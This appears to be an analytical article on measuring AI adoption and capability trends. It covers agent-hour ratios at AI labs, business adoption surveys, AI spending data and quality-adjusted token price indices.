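AI companies can see far more of their employees' work than of their customers'. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) compared the hours that agents and employees worked. By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, not counting fully autonomous agents. With both kinds included, agents first worked more hours than employees in March, according to Tencent Technology's Chinese account of the study.

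The ratio of agent hours to human hours does not measure task length. Six agent hours for each human hour could mean six agents doing short jobs in parallel through the working day, or two agents running day and night on long ones. Waiting time also makes the ratio harder to interpret. About 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person, according to a Korean summary on the PyTorch forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80 per cent as a share of delays rather than of all session time, but Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also reports that agents waited longer than they worked. Anyone building a similar series should exclude waiting time, because at 80 per cent, a session open for six hours contains little more than one hour of work.

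Hochstein also notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study's output figures help a little with this question. The Korean summary reports that engineers were saving 5.1 times as many sets of code changes per person as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote, so the extra code was probably not just waste. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and may have done so just as they started a big project.

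OpenAI's agents were later to overtake people in total hours worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. The Korean summary gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for Anthropic's research organisation in August. The companies may count agent hours differently. Their models are of similar strength, so the sixfold gap shows that the ratio depends heavily on working habits and measurement.

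OpenAI also sorts its researchers' requests by how long each would take a person, and uses an AI system to classify the outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so these rates, like the Claude.ai curve, measure how people and agents perform together.

OpenAI published an update in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with a stricter measure that counts only tasks agents finished without help. In October they completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Because the task length is fixed, we can translate this into growth in a time horizon. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.85-fold. Suppose success falls from 80 to 50 per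 cent when tasks become five times as long, which means that the odds fall fourfold. The length at which agents succeed half the time then grew by a factor of

$$5^{\,\ln 2.85 / \ln 4} \approx 3.4$$

in seven months, which is a doubling about every four months. If it takes tasks three times or ten times as long to produce the same fall, the doubling time is about six months or about three. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is within that range.

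The usage data support METR's growth rate much better than its estimate of how long a job a model can do. Naam also found a large gap in job length at 80 per cent success. Agents at OpenAI succeeded on slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon for unaided research work was probably between two and three hours in October, while METR's tests gave public models a horizon of several working days. Besides the messiness of real work, one reason for the gap may be that researchers give agents vague instructions because they expect to correct them later.

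Part of OpenAI's increase may come from a change in the mix of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of training-run monitoring but failed at 75 per cent of the coding for inference, the software that runs finished models. If those rates applied to two-to-four-hour tasks, moving 20 per cent of the tasks from inference coding to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 11 points even if agents had not improved. OpenAI's September figures show that the use of agents for monitoring rose notably between January and August. But 43 per cent of the tasks would have had to move to explain the whole increase, so at least some of it is probably real.

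Staff at AI companies are very unusual users. Many of them build or study the models and know where they fail, and they can ask a colleague to fix the tool. Cost hardly limits them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 by the November update, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000. Much of their work is software, which is easier to check than a legal opinion. Their employers also have a stake in the result, since OpenAI had aimed to have an automated research intern by September and cited these measurements when it announced that it had succeeded.

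Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. That is plausible for which kinds of work agents take over first, but less plausible for how quickly they do so. An insurance company has no reason to reach six agent hours per employee hour on the same schedule. Records from AI labs are best used as evidence of what people hand over when price, access and training are not obstacles, so they are a better check on capability than on adoption.

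### How to build a fair trend

An analyst can measure the trend fairly by following a fixed group, made up of everyone who was active in the first month, including those who later use the tool less or give it up. Newcomers form separate groups by the month they joined. Most published samples have too few sessions per person for this. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions each, which is enough to describe the users as a whole but too few to follow individuals over time.

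The mix of tasks also needs to stay fixed, as in the calculation for the automation share. Each period should contain whole weeks, because Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that at weekends people use Claude Code less for backend architecture and debugging and more for projects such as designing AI agents. The fixed categories should be narrow enough to separate monitoring a training run from writing the code for one.

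People outside the company should then estimate how long each task in a random sample would take a professional. They should see the request and the files but not the date, the model used or the outcome, since a rater who knows that an agent finished in four minutes may decide the job was small. Professionals should do some of the tasks while being timed, so that the analyst can measure how accurate the estimates are. If a model rates the remaining tasks, the same version must rate tasks from every period, and the analyst can use the human sample to correct its ratings.

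Judging whether an agent succeeded requires evidence from outside the conversation. For software, this could be whether a colleague accepted the change and whether it was still in use a month later. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has linked Claude Code logs to records from GitHub, where programmers store and review code, so data for this test exist. Other work is harder to track, but an accountant can record whether a reconciliation needed correcting. The analyst should count unaided successes separately from successes after help, and report how many cases are unclear. OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its September success rates. If agents succeed in 46 per cent of the clear cases and 20 per cent of all cases are unclear, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 per cent.

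The hardest problem is users' choice of tasks, because usage records contain only the work that people handed over. To correct for this, the analyst can start with a list of all the work, such as a software team's queue of requested changes, and have the raters estimate the length of every item, including the ones people did themselves. The analyst can then report the share of all jobs of each length that agents completed without help. For the engineers with 100 four-hour jobs, this share rises from 31 to 53 per cent, while the success rate in the usage records stays at about 65 per cent. The analyst could also give an agent a small random sample of the jobs people did themselves, to find out whether it would have failed or nobody had thought to use it.

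## Reading surveys of workers and firms

Unlike usage records, surveys include people and firms that don't use AI, so they can provide an adoption rate, the share of a population that uses AI. Published rates for 2026 range from about 20 per cent of American businesses to almost 90 per cent of the organisations in an international survey. Both figures can be right because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

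### Who answers and what counts as use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether each used AI in the last two weeks. In August 2026, 22 per cent said they had, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, looks at its customers' transactions instead of asking them. It counts a business as an adopter if merchant names or the items on a bill show a payment for an AI product, according to LPL's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here*. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), put the rate at 56.8 per cent for October 2026.

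Nearly nine in ten people surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026 said their organisation regularly uses AI, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Surveys that ask workers about their own use give lower figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) puts use on the job at about 35 to 40 per cent.

| Instrument | Who is in it | What counts as use | Latest figure |
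|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | American businesses with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 22% (August 2026) |
| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 American businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use by the organisation in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May and June 2026) |
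| Worker surveys | American workers | Own use on the job | 35 to 40% (published June 2026) |
| Economic Index Survey | About 9,700 regular users of Claude | Share of their tasks that AI could do | No adoption rate, since everyone in it uses AI |

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from what each survey counts. For example, an economy might have nine firms of 10 workers and one firm of 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40 per cent of its staff use it themselves, a survey of firms would find 10 per cent adoption. A survey of workers would find 36 per cent if the question is about their own use, and 91 per cent if it is about their employer's.

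Real firms have the same pattern in a milder form. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows Census adoption rates for August 2026 rising from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from big organisations, and 36 per cent work at organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars.

Ramp's sample skews the other way on firm size, but it also raises the measured adoption rate because its customers include many startups and technology firms. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts adoption in March 2026 at 50.4 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent in the government's data. The index also misses free tools, so it probably understates use among Ramp's customers while overstating it for the country. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of "all businesses"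 paying for AI in September at more than half, apparently from Ramp's 55.9 per cent, which covers only Ramp's customers.

The share of people counted as AI users also depends on the period a survey asks about. In an office of 100 people, 45 might have used AI at some point this year, 30 in the last two weeks and 12 today. The polling company Gallup therefore asks employees how often they use AI at work. The Real-Time Population Survey, which covers working-age Americans, also asks how much time they spend using it, so its results can show how much people use AI as well as whether they use it.

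Two other kinds of survey are useful for narrower questions. Researchers in Denmark link workers' survey answers to government records of pay and hours. They can then compare AI adopters with similar workers who did not adopt, without relying on workers to report changes in their own pay or hours. Developer surveys such as Stack Overflow's recruit volunteers through a programming website. Developers took up AI early, and these surveys reach the ones most interested in new tools, so the adoption rates they find are a poor guide to adoption among other people.

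### How a new question nearly doubled the Census rate

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "any of its business functions". EIG, an American think tank, reports that 10 per cent of businesses answered yes to the old question in September 2025 and 17.3 per cent to the new one in November.

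Almost none of the jump came from growth in adoption, which had risen by 4.0 percentage points under the old wording in the year to October 2025. At that pace, a month or two would have added well under one point. The rest came from businesses that used AI in marketing, accounting or administration and had to answer no under the old wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company might not have known how to answer, since it doesn't make goods in the ordinary sense.

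With the wording held fixed, adoption grew by two-thirds in a year, faster than the year before, when it rose by only 2.3 points. Joining the two series would make it appear to have nearly tripled, from 6 per cent in October 2024 to 17.3 per cent thirteen months later. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fitted two straight lines to the old series alone and found that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the date of the bend was chosen from the data, a method likely to find some bend in any noisy series.

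The reworded Census question may still substantially undercount AI use. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among European firms that use AI, only about 21 per cent use it in production, and 35 per cent use it in marketing and sales. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European ratio of production use to any use to the American production figure of 7 per cent from early 2025, and predicted that 34 per cent of American firms were using AI for some purpose. The rate measured with the reworded Census question was half that. A list of named technologies probably reminds respondents of uses that a single general question does not, and rates were also higher in special Census supplements with longer lists.

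Multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of new to old where the two series meet, makes them comparable with the new ones only if marketing and office uses grew in step with production. Separate trends for the two periods are safer. Under the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3 to 22 per cent in about nine months, or roughly 6 percentage points a year. That is a faster rise than before in percentage points but a slower one in relative terms, at 38 per cent a year compared with 67 per cent under the old wording.

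### Why an adoption rate cannot keep up

Adoption has a ceiling of 100 per cent, while the ECI and time horizons have none. Something that starts at 20 per cent can double only twice before it has nearly run out of room. The usual model of this is the logistic curve, in which people or firms that have adopted influence those that have not:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,(1-p)$$

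Here $p$ is the adoption rate and $k$ sets the speed of spread. The second form gives growth in proportion to the current level, which is how people usually quote growth in revenue or tokens. Suppose $k$ is 1 a year and never changes, because the product, its price and everyone's reasons for buying it stay the same:

| Adoption rate | Growth relative to its level, per year | Growth in percentage points, per year |
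|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16 |
| 60% | 40% | 24 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 |

Adoption takes about 1.8 years to rise from 20 to 60 per cent, and its proportional growth rate halves in that time even though the technology has not changed. Demand would appear to be fading on a plot of growth rates but picking up on a plot of percentage-point gains. If a fifth of firms had no use for AI, the ceiling would be 80 per cent, and growth at 60 per cent adoption would be down to 25 per cent a year.

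Adoption rates in surveys of large organisations are already near their ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, and McKinsey's figure for 2026 is still just under 90 per cent. Over the same period, METR's time horizons grew roughly tenfold a year. The survey figure had almost no room to rise in response, whatever the gains were worth.

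The ceiling doesn't explain every slowdown, and the formula lets us check. Ramp's adoption rate was 45 per cent in November 2025, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, and 56 per cent in July 2026, according to TechInformed. Those two figures give a $k$ of about 0.66 a year. If $k$ had stayed the same, adoption would have risen by about 4 percentage points between July and October. The monthly gains Ramp reported add up to about 2. So the spread of AI among Ramp's customers slowed by more than the approach to 100 per cent can explain.

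The cause could simply be a change in Ramp's customers. The index grew from more than 70,000 businesses in the summer to more than 85,000 in the autumn. If the new businesses were 10 points less likely to pay for AI, and Ramp simply added them to the sample, they would have lowered the rate by almost 2 points. Adoption had also fallen before and then recovered. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* reported a fall to 43.8 per cent in September 2025, the second that year. Ramp attributed the lack of growth in November to the fading effect of earlier model improvements. Growth resumed after that winter's coding agents came out, which fits this explanation, but one pause and one recovery are weak evidence for it.

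For the Census survey, the same calculation gives a $k$ of about 0.55 in the last year of the old question and about 0.4 under the new one. The underlying spread may therefore have been slower under the new question, even though the share rose faster in percentage points. The comparison is rough because $k$ may differ between production and office uses.

### Asking how much, not whether

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced that the company would shift its attention to intensity of use because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". If the trend up to July continued, Ramp's own adoption rate would take about four more years to reach 95 per cent. The shift is still a good idea, because an adoption rate counts a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that runs agents all day.

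Spending per employee distinguishes light users of AI from heavy ones, though it also depends on price. In October 2026 the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI. The top tenth spent $801, and the top 1 per cent spent a median of about $10,200, over 600 times as much as the typical firm. Spending can also change when adoption barely does. That month the median firm's spending rose by 6 per cent, while the adoption rate rose by one percentage point, a relative increase of less than 2 per cent.

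Hours of use avoid the price problem, but they can fall as models improve. If a new model finishes in ten minutes what used to take an hour of prompting, its users may report fewer hours and more completed work.

The timing of use can show whether people are still directing AI, which neither hours nor dollars can show. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents working around the clock would spread business token use evenly over the week, with about 14 per cent on Sundays. The Sunday share instead fell from 9.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5 per cent for ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

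That is good evidence against the idea that unattended agents already dominate, at least among Ramp's customers. It is weaker evidence of how fast their use is growing. If total tokens rose by more than 56 per cent over the period, Sunday tokens rose too. It is also consistent with people delegating longer tasks, because an agent can do a person's full day of work in a single morning.

The survey questions closest to capability are those about the share of tasks AI can do. In its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked respondents to estimate what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it could do in twelve months. Respondents chose from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten picked a higher band for next year than for today, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly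 all of their tasks by then.

Anthropic linked the answers to a sample of each person's sessions to compare what people believe with how they work. People who hand over whole tasks put AI's share higher. They may have learned from experience what AI can do, or they may delegate because they already believed in it. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 points lower than those in their first year.

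Anthropic drew the respondents from Claude's users and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, so they are not typical workers. Their answers are opinions about what AI could do, not records of what it did. The survey would be much more valuable if Anthropic asked the same people the same questions in spring 2027, because readers could then check the earlier forecasts against the new answers.

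### Adoption by occupation and industry

If capability drives adoption, AI should have spread furthest in the fields where models score best, and in programming it has. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. People in computer and mathematical jobs make up about 30 per cent of Anthropic's respondents and 4 per cent of American employment, though that gap describes Claude's regular users, not adoption rates. In the Census survey, the information sector, which includes software companies, had the highest adoption rate of any sector in March 2026, at 45 per cent.

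The match is less impressive than it looks because software companies try most new software early, and many of them now sell AI products themselves. The information sector was already well ahead in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents worked well, with about 18 per cent of its businesses using AI in production.

Outside programming, AI use does not closely track benchmark scores. Customer support's share of classified spending on Ramp rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian expects such work to rely on cheaper, faster models rather than the highest-scoring ones, so this growth may owe more to price than to the latest gains in capability. Workers' expectations don't follow the benchmarks either. In Anthropic's survey, software engineers and construction managers expected about the same increase in the share of their tasks that AI could do.

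The most detailed comparison of industries comes from company filings. For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used the annual reports that large listed American companies must file, in which the law forbids materially misleading statements. They extracted every paragraph containing an AI-related keyword and had the language model GPT-5-mini score each company from 1 (no sign of current adoption) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). They then checked the scoring by hand.

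In 2025, 11 per cent of companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, which means production use with an expected financial result. The two groups together made up 5 per cent in 2022. In 2025, 62 per cent of technology companies scored 4 or 5, which implies about 14 per cent of all other companies did. Among banks, 85 per cent scored 3 and none scored 5. More than half of energy companies showed no adoption.

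To validate the scores, Yu and colleagues averaged them by industry and compared them with two other measures. The correlation with the Census survey was 0.76, using the old question and data from 2023 and 2024. The correlation with Ramp's adoption rates was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. The three sources cover different companies: the index includes very large ones, while Ramp's customers tend to be small. Their agreement is therefore a good sign that they all rank industries in roughly the right order.

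The correlation across industries doesn't validate the levels, because it would be a perfect 1 even if Ramp's rate were exactly three times the Census rate in every industry. It doesn't validate the growth rates either, because each correlation compares industries within one period. Averaging also hides differences between companies, since an industry where every company scores 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5.

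Agreement among measures of adoption is even weaker evidence about capability. A company that buys AI subscriptions because its rivals have them will appear in Ramp's payments, report using AI to the Census Bureau and mention AI in its annual report, whether or not the tools help. Yu and colleagues found no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee. Revenue per employee is a crude measure of productivity, and the gains may come later, but the result is a reminder that even three measures of adoption together don't show how much companies benefit from AI.

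### The reported fall in business spending

In September 2026 several news stories reported that businesses were spending less on AI, based on one figure in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Among the top 1 per cent of firms by AI spending, median monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7 per cent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, linked the fall to cheaper tokens and to the optimistic assumptions behind data-centre investment.

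The figure covered a small group, and Ramp warned that it was volatile and open to revision. The revisions turned out to be larger than the fall itself. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an investor's blog post, gives the next set of numbers, and Kharazian's November post allows one more update:

| Month of 2026 | First reported, per employee | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
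| July | $7,401 | $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | about $8,570 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,400 |
| October | about $10,200 | |

Ramp compared August's incomplete figure with a July figure that late transactions had already raised, which would tend to exaggerate a fall. But the fall grew to 13 per cent when August's late transactions arrived. The dip was real, at least in this sample, and it was over by October, when spending in the top 1 per cent and total AI spending on Ramp both reached new highs.

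SaaStr and Kharazian blame the slowdown mainly on price cuts. SaaStr dismisses the summer holidays because their effect would have to be about two and a half times as large as the Christmas dip to explain Anthropic's whole third-quarter slowdown. Holidays look more plausible for August alone, since a drop like the one SaaStr reports for Christmas, about 20 per cent for two weeks, would take 9 per cent off a month's spending. Prices also kept falling in the autumn, by 21 per cent in a month according to Kharazian, while the heaviest spenders were increasing their bills. Price cuts are the better explanation for the slow growth across the whole period, but holidays fit the drop and recovery better.

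A brief cut by some heavy users in August is consistent with the 47 per cent growth in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue that Nolan reports, because a quarterly total is a poor guide to a single month. If Anthropic had earned its end-of-July rate of 5.4 billion dollars a month throughout the quarter, revenue would still have been about 41 per cent above the second quarter. SaaStr estimates that revenue grew by only 3 to 4 per cent a month in August and September.

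The two sources also cover different customers. Ramp's index covers American businesses that use Ramp's cards and bill payment, while the AI companies also sell to consumers, foreign firms and large enterprises that pay in other ways. SaaStr concludes from Ramp's data that a few hundred companies supply most of the leading developers' revenue, because 1 per cent of firms account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. That share applies only to Ramp's customers, and the rest of the market may not be as concentrated.

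The gap between the sources was still there in October. Ramp's customers spent 0.5 per cent more on Anthropic's tokens than in September, while Sacra's estimate of an 80 billion dollar run rate at the end of the month implies average growth of about 7 per cent a month since July. An analyst who predicted Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's monthly changes would have been far too low. Anthropic's revenue was still not a reason to dismiss the August dip, because some of the heaviest users did cut back.

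## Separating capability from price

SaaStr and Kharazian blamed price cuts for the slow growth in AI spending over the summer. To check an explanation like that, an analyst has to split the change in revenue into a change in price and a change in quantity. In logarithms the two parts add up exactly:

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{R_0} = \ln\frac{P_1}{P_0} + \ln\frac{Q_1}{Q_0}$$

Here $R$ is revenue, $P$ is the average price per token and $Q$ is the number of tokens, with 0 marking the earlier period and 1 the later one. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites figures from the cloud platform Vercel. Between June and July 2026, the number of OpenAI tokens passing through Vercel nearly doubled, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent. The average price per token must therefore have fallen by about 40 per cent.

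The average price can fall without a price cut if customers switch to smaller models or their agents reread more cached text, as in the bug-fixing example. It can also stay flat while customers get far more for their money.

### Two price series that disagree

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured the price of AI in two ways, mainly with data from OpenRouter. They tracked the cheapest model available at each level of a benchmark index, and found that the lowest price for models about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years. They also calculated the average price customers paid, which barely changed during 2025. The input price stayed close to $1 per million tokens, and the output price moved between about $2 and $4.

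Both results can be right because customers kept moving to better models. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on the index, while the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. Developers of closed models (those whose trained parameters are not public) also tend to keep a model's price fixed and launch its successor at a similar price. For example, a customer who moved from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet got a better model at nearly the same price per token.

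The 1,000-fold fall in price overstates what a typical customer gained, because most customers don't buy the cheapest model at a given score. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar scores, yet closed models handled most of the tokens. Either the index doesn't measure some qualities that customers care about, or customers pay extra for a familiar brand and better support.

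### A quality-adjusted index from three models

A quality-adjusted price index estimates how the price of a fixed level of capability changes across the market. Suppose that models A and B are on sale in year one and model C joins them in year two. Prices are per million tokens:

| Model | Capability score | Price in year one | Price in year two | Share of tokens, year one | Share of tokens, year two |
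|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | $2 | $2 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 150 | $6 | $6 | 80% | 10% |
| C | 160 | not on sale | $6 | | 70% |

In year one, ten extra points of capability tripled the price. If that pattern continued above B, a model with C's score would have cost 18 dollars in year one. C costs 6 dollars, so capability at that level has become two-thirds cheaper, even though the prices of A and B have not changed.

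To combine these changes into one index $I$, the analyst compares each model's year-two price $p_m$ with the year-one price for the same capability, $\hat p_m$, and weights the result by the model's share of spending, $w_m$:

$$\ln I = \sum_m w_m \ln\frac{p_m}{\hat p_m}$$

C accounts for 81 per cent of spending in year two, so the index falls to 41 per cent of its starting level. Other ways of measuring the price give very different answers:

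| Measure | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid per token | 100 | 100 |
| Price of the models on sale in both years | 100 | 100 |
| Quality-adjusted price, each model counting equally | 100 | 69 |
| Quality-adjusted price, weighted by spending | 100 | 41 |

If revenue tripled between the two years, the number of tokens also tripled, because the average price stayed at $5.20. Dividing revenue growth by the quality-adjusted index instead gives 7.3-fold growth, which counts each of C's tokens as worth more than one of B's.

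This 7.3-fold growth can't confirm the benchmark trend, because the benchmark scores went into the calculation. If leaked test questions had inflated C's score and its true capability were 155, a model of that level would have cost about 10.40 dollars in year one, and the weighted index would fall only to 64. The ranking would be the same, with C still first, but much of the apparent price fall would be gone.

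A customer's choice between two models at the same price avoids this circularity. When Claude 4 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OpenRouter immediately fell by about as much as use of the new model rose, according to Demirer and colleagues. The two models' prices were almost identical, so the customers who switched presumably thought the new one was better. We can't tell from this how much better they thought it was, and some may have switched only because an app changed its default model.

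### Why estimates of the price fall differ so much

Published estimates run from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers hold different things constant. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models into price tiers, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies a regression version of the three-model method to 21,024 posted prices.

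| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score | About three years | 9-fold to 900-fold a year |
| Demirer and colleagues | GPT-4's level on an index | About two years | About 1,000-fold in total |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, counting all tokens used | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Du | Price tier | 2020 to 2026 | Halves every 1.1 years (economy) or 1.55 years (mid-range); almost no trend for flagships |
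| Zhu | Capability score, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold a year |

The highest estimates of how fast prices fall come from tracking the lowest price of reaching a score that only the best models had recently achieved. This price falls quickly because the first model to reach the score is usually expensive and cheaper ones soon follow. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

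Du reports that token prices fell about 600-fold, from $60 per million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Flash is also a far better model, so the price for constant quality fell even more. But the comparison is between an expensive model and an economy-tier one. At Du's rate for the economy tier, prices would have fallen only about 19-fold over the same period.

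Du's fitted curve explains only 3 per cent of the variation in flagship model prices. This is partly because flagships are defined as models priced at 5 dollars or more per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that leaves the group. Developers also kept introducing expensive new reasoning models. The result fits the flat average price that Demirer and colleagues found, and is a good reason not to treat a stable flagship price as a sign of stalled progress.

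Zhu shows that the prices of existing models fell by only 7 per cent a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40 per cent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from more capable models arriving at similar prices. Half of that fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The quality-adjusted index did not fall from January to July 2026, though that was before the autumn price cuts that Kharazian described.

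The problem with C's inflated score also arises in Zhu's work. Six of the benchmarks behind the capability scale behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one way of handling measurement error it reduced the estimated annual price fall from 53 to 30 per cent. Under Zhu's main method, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. An analyst should therefore report the fall in quality-adjusted price as a range, which in Zhu's work is about 29 to 59 per cent a year.

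The price of a completed task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Zhu could not tell whether the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell or rose, mostly because all the available token counts came from summer 2026. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about 13-fold a year from 2023, but Zhu's data cover too few of the same models to test this estimate.

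Price also affects the capability trend. While the cost of matching an old score fell, the cost of running the newest frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the graduate-level science test improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. A customer with a fixed budget would have seen slower progress than the benchmark record suggests, so it makes sense to compare revenue with a constant-cost capability trend as well as the usual one.

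### How much more people buy when prices fall

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is constant, then

$$Q \propto P^{\,\varepsilon}, \qquad R \propto P^{\,1+\varepsilon}$$

At an elasticity of exactly −1, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged because the extra sales make up for the lower price. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11. At that value, halving the price multiplies tokens by about 2.2 but revenue by only about 1.08. An analyst who used tokens to measure progress would see demand more than double even though the model was the same.

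The estimate comes from open-weight models, which many companies host at different prices. A simple comparison across all models gave −0.55, but better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing different hosts of the same model gave −1.08. Also adjusting for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity gave −1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5. Halving the price could therefore lower revenue by as much as 20 per cent or raise it by as much as 45 per cent.

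This elasticity is for one host of one model, which can win customers from other hosts by cutting its price. Suppose a host sells a billion tokens a day and cuts its price by 1 per cent. It gains 11 million tokens a day, of which 9 million come from rivals and 2 million are new use. If every host made the same cut, none would gain from the others, and total use would rise by 0.2 per cent. The market's elasticity would be −0.2, and halving every price would raise token use by 15 per cent and cut revenue by 43 per cent.

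OpenRouter's automatic routing may also inflate the measured response to price. The software can choose a host partly by price, so some of the measured switching happens without a customer deciding to switch. For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues think short-run demand across the whole market is less elastic than their estimate, but they say the long-run response could be much larger because firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

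Aubakirova and colleagues, also using OpenRouter data, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about −0.06, and called demand relatively inelastic. But they compared different models, so their figure has the same weakness as the −0.55 estimate, and they did not try to establish cause. Their −0.06 is not the market's elasticity, and the −1.11 estimate measures something different. The market's short-run elasticity probably lies between 0 and −1, but neither team measured it.

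An improvement in the model works differently from a price cut. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, describe a single seller facing a demand curve that shifts upwards when quality improves:

$$p = \omega f(q) - \delta t$$

Here $p$ is the price, $t$ is the number of tokens sold, $q$ is the model's quality, and $f$ rises with quality. The constants $\omega$ and $\delta$ set how strongly price responds to quality and to the amount sold. Suppose the curve starts at $p = 10 - t$, with the price in dollars per million tokens and $t$ in trillions. At 6 dollars, the seller sells 4 trillion tokens and earns 24 million dollars. If it cuts the price to 4 dollars, it sells 6 trillion tokens and still earns 24 million. If it instead improves the model so that the curve becomes $p = 14 - t$, it can sell 6 trillion tokens at 8 dollars and earn 48 million.

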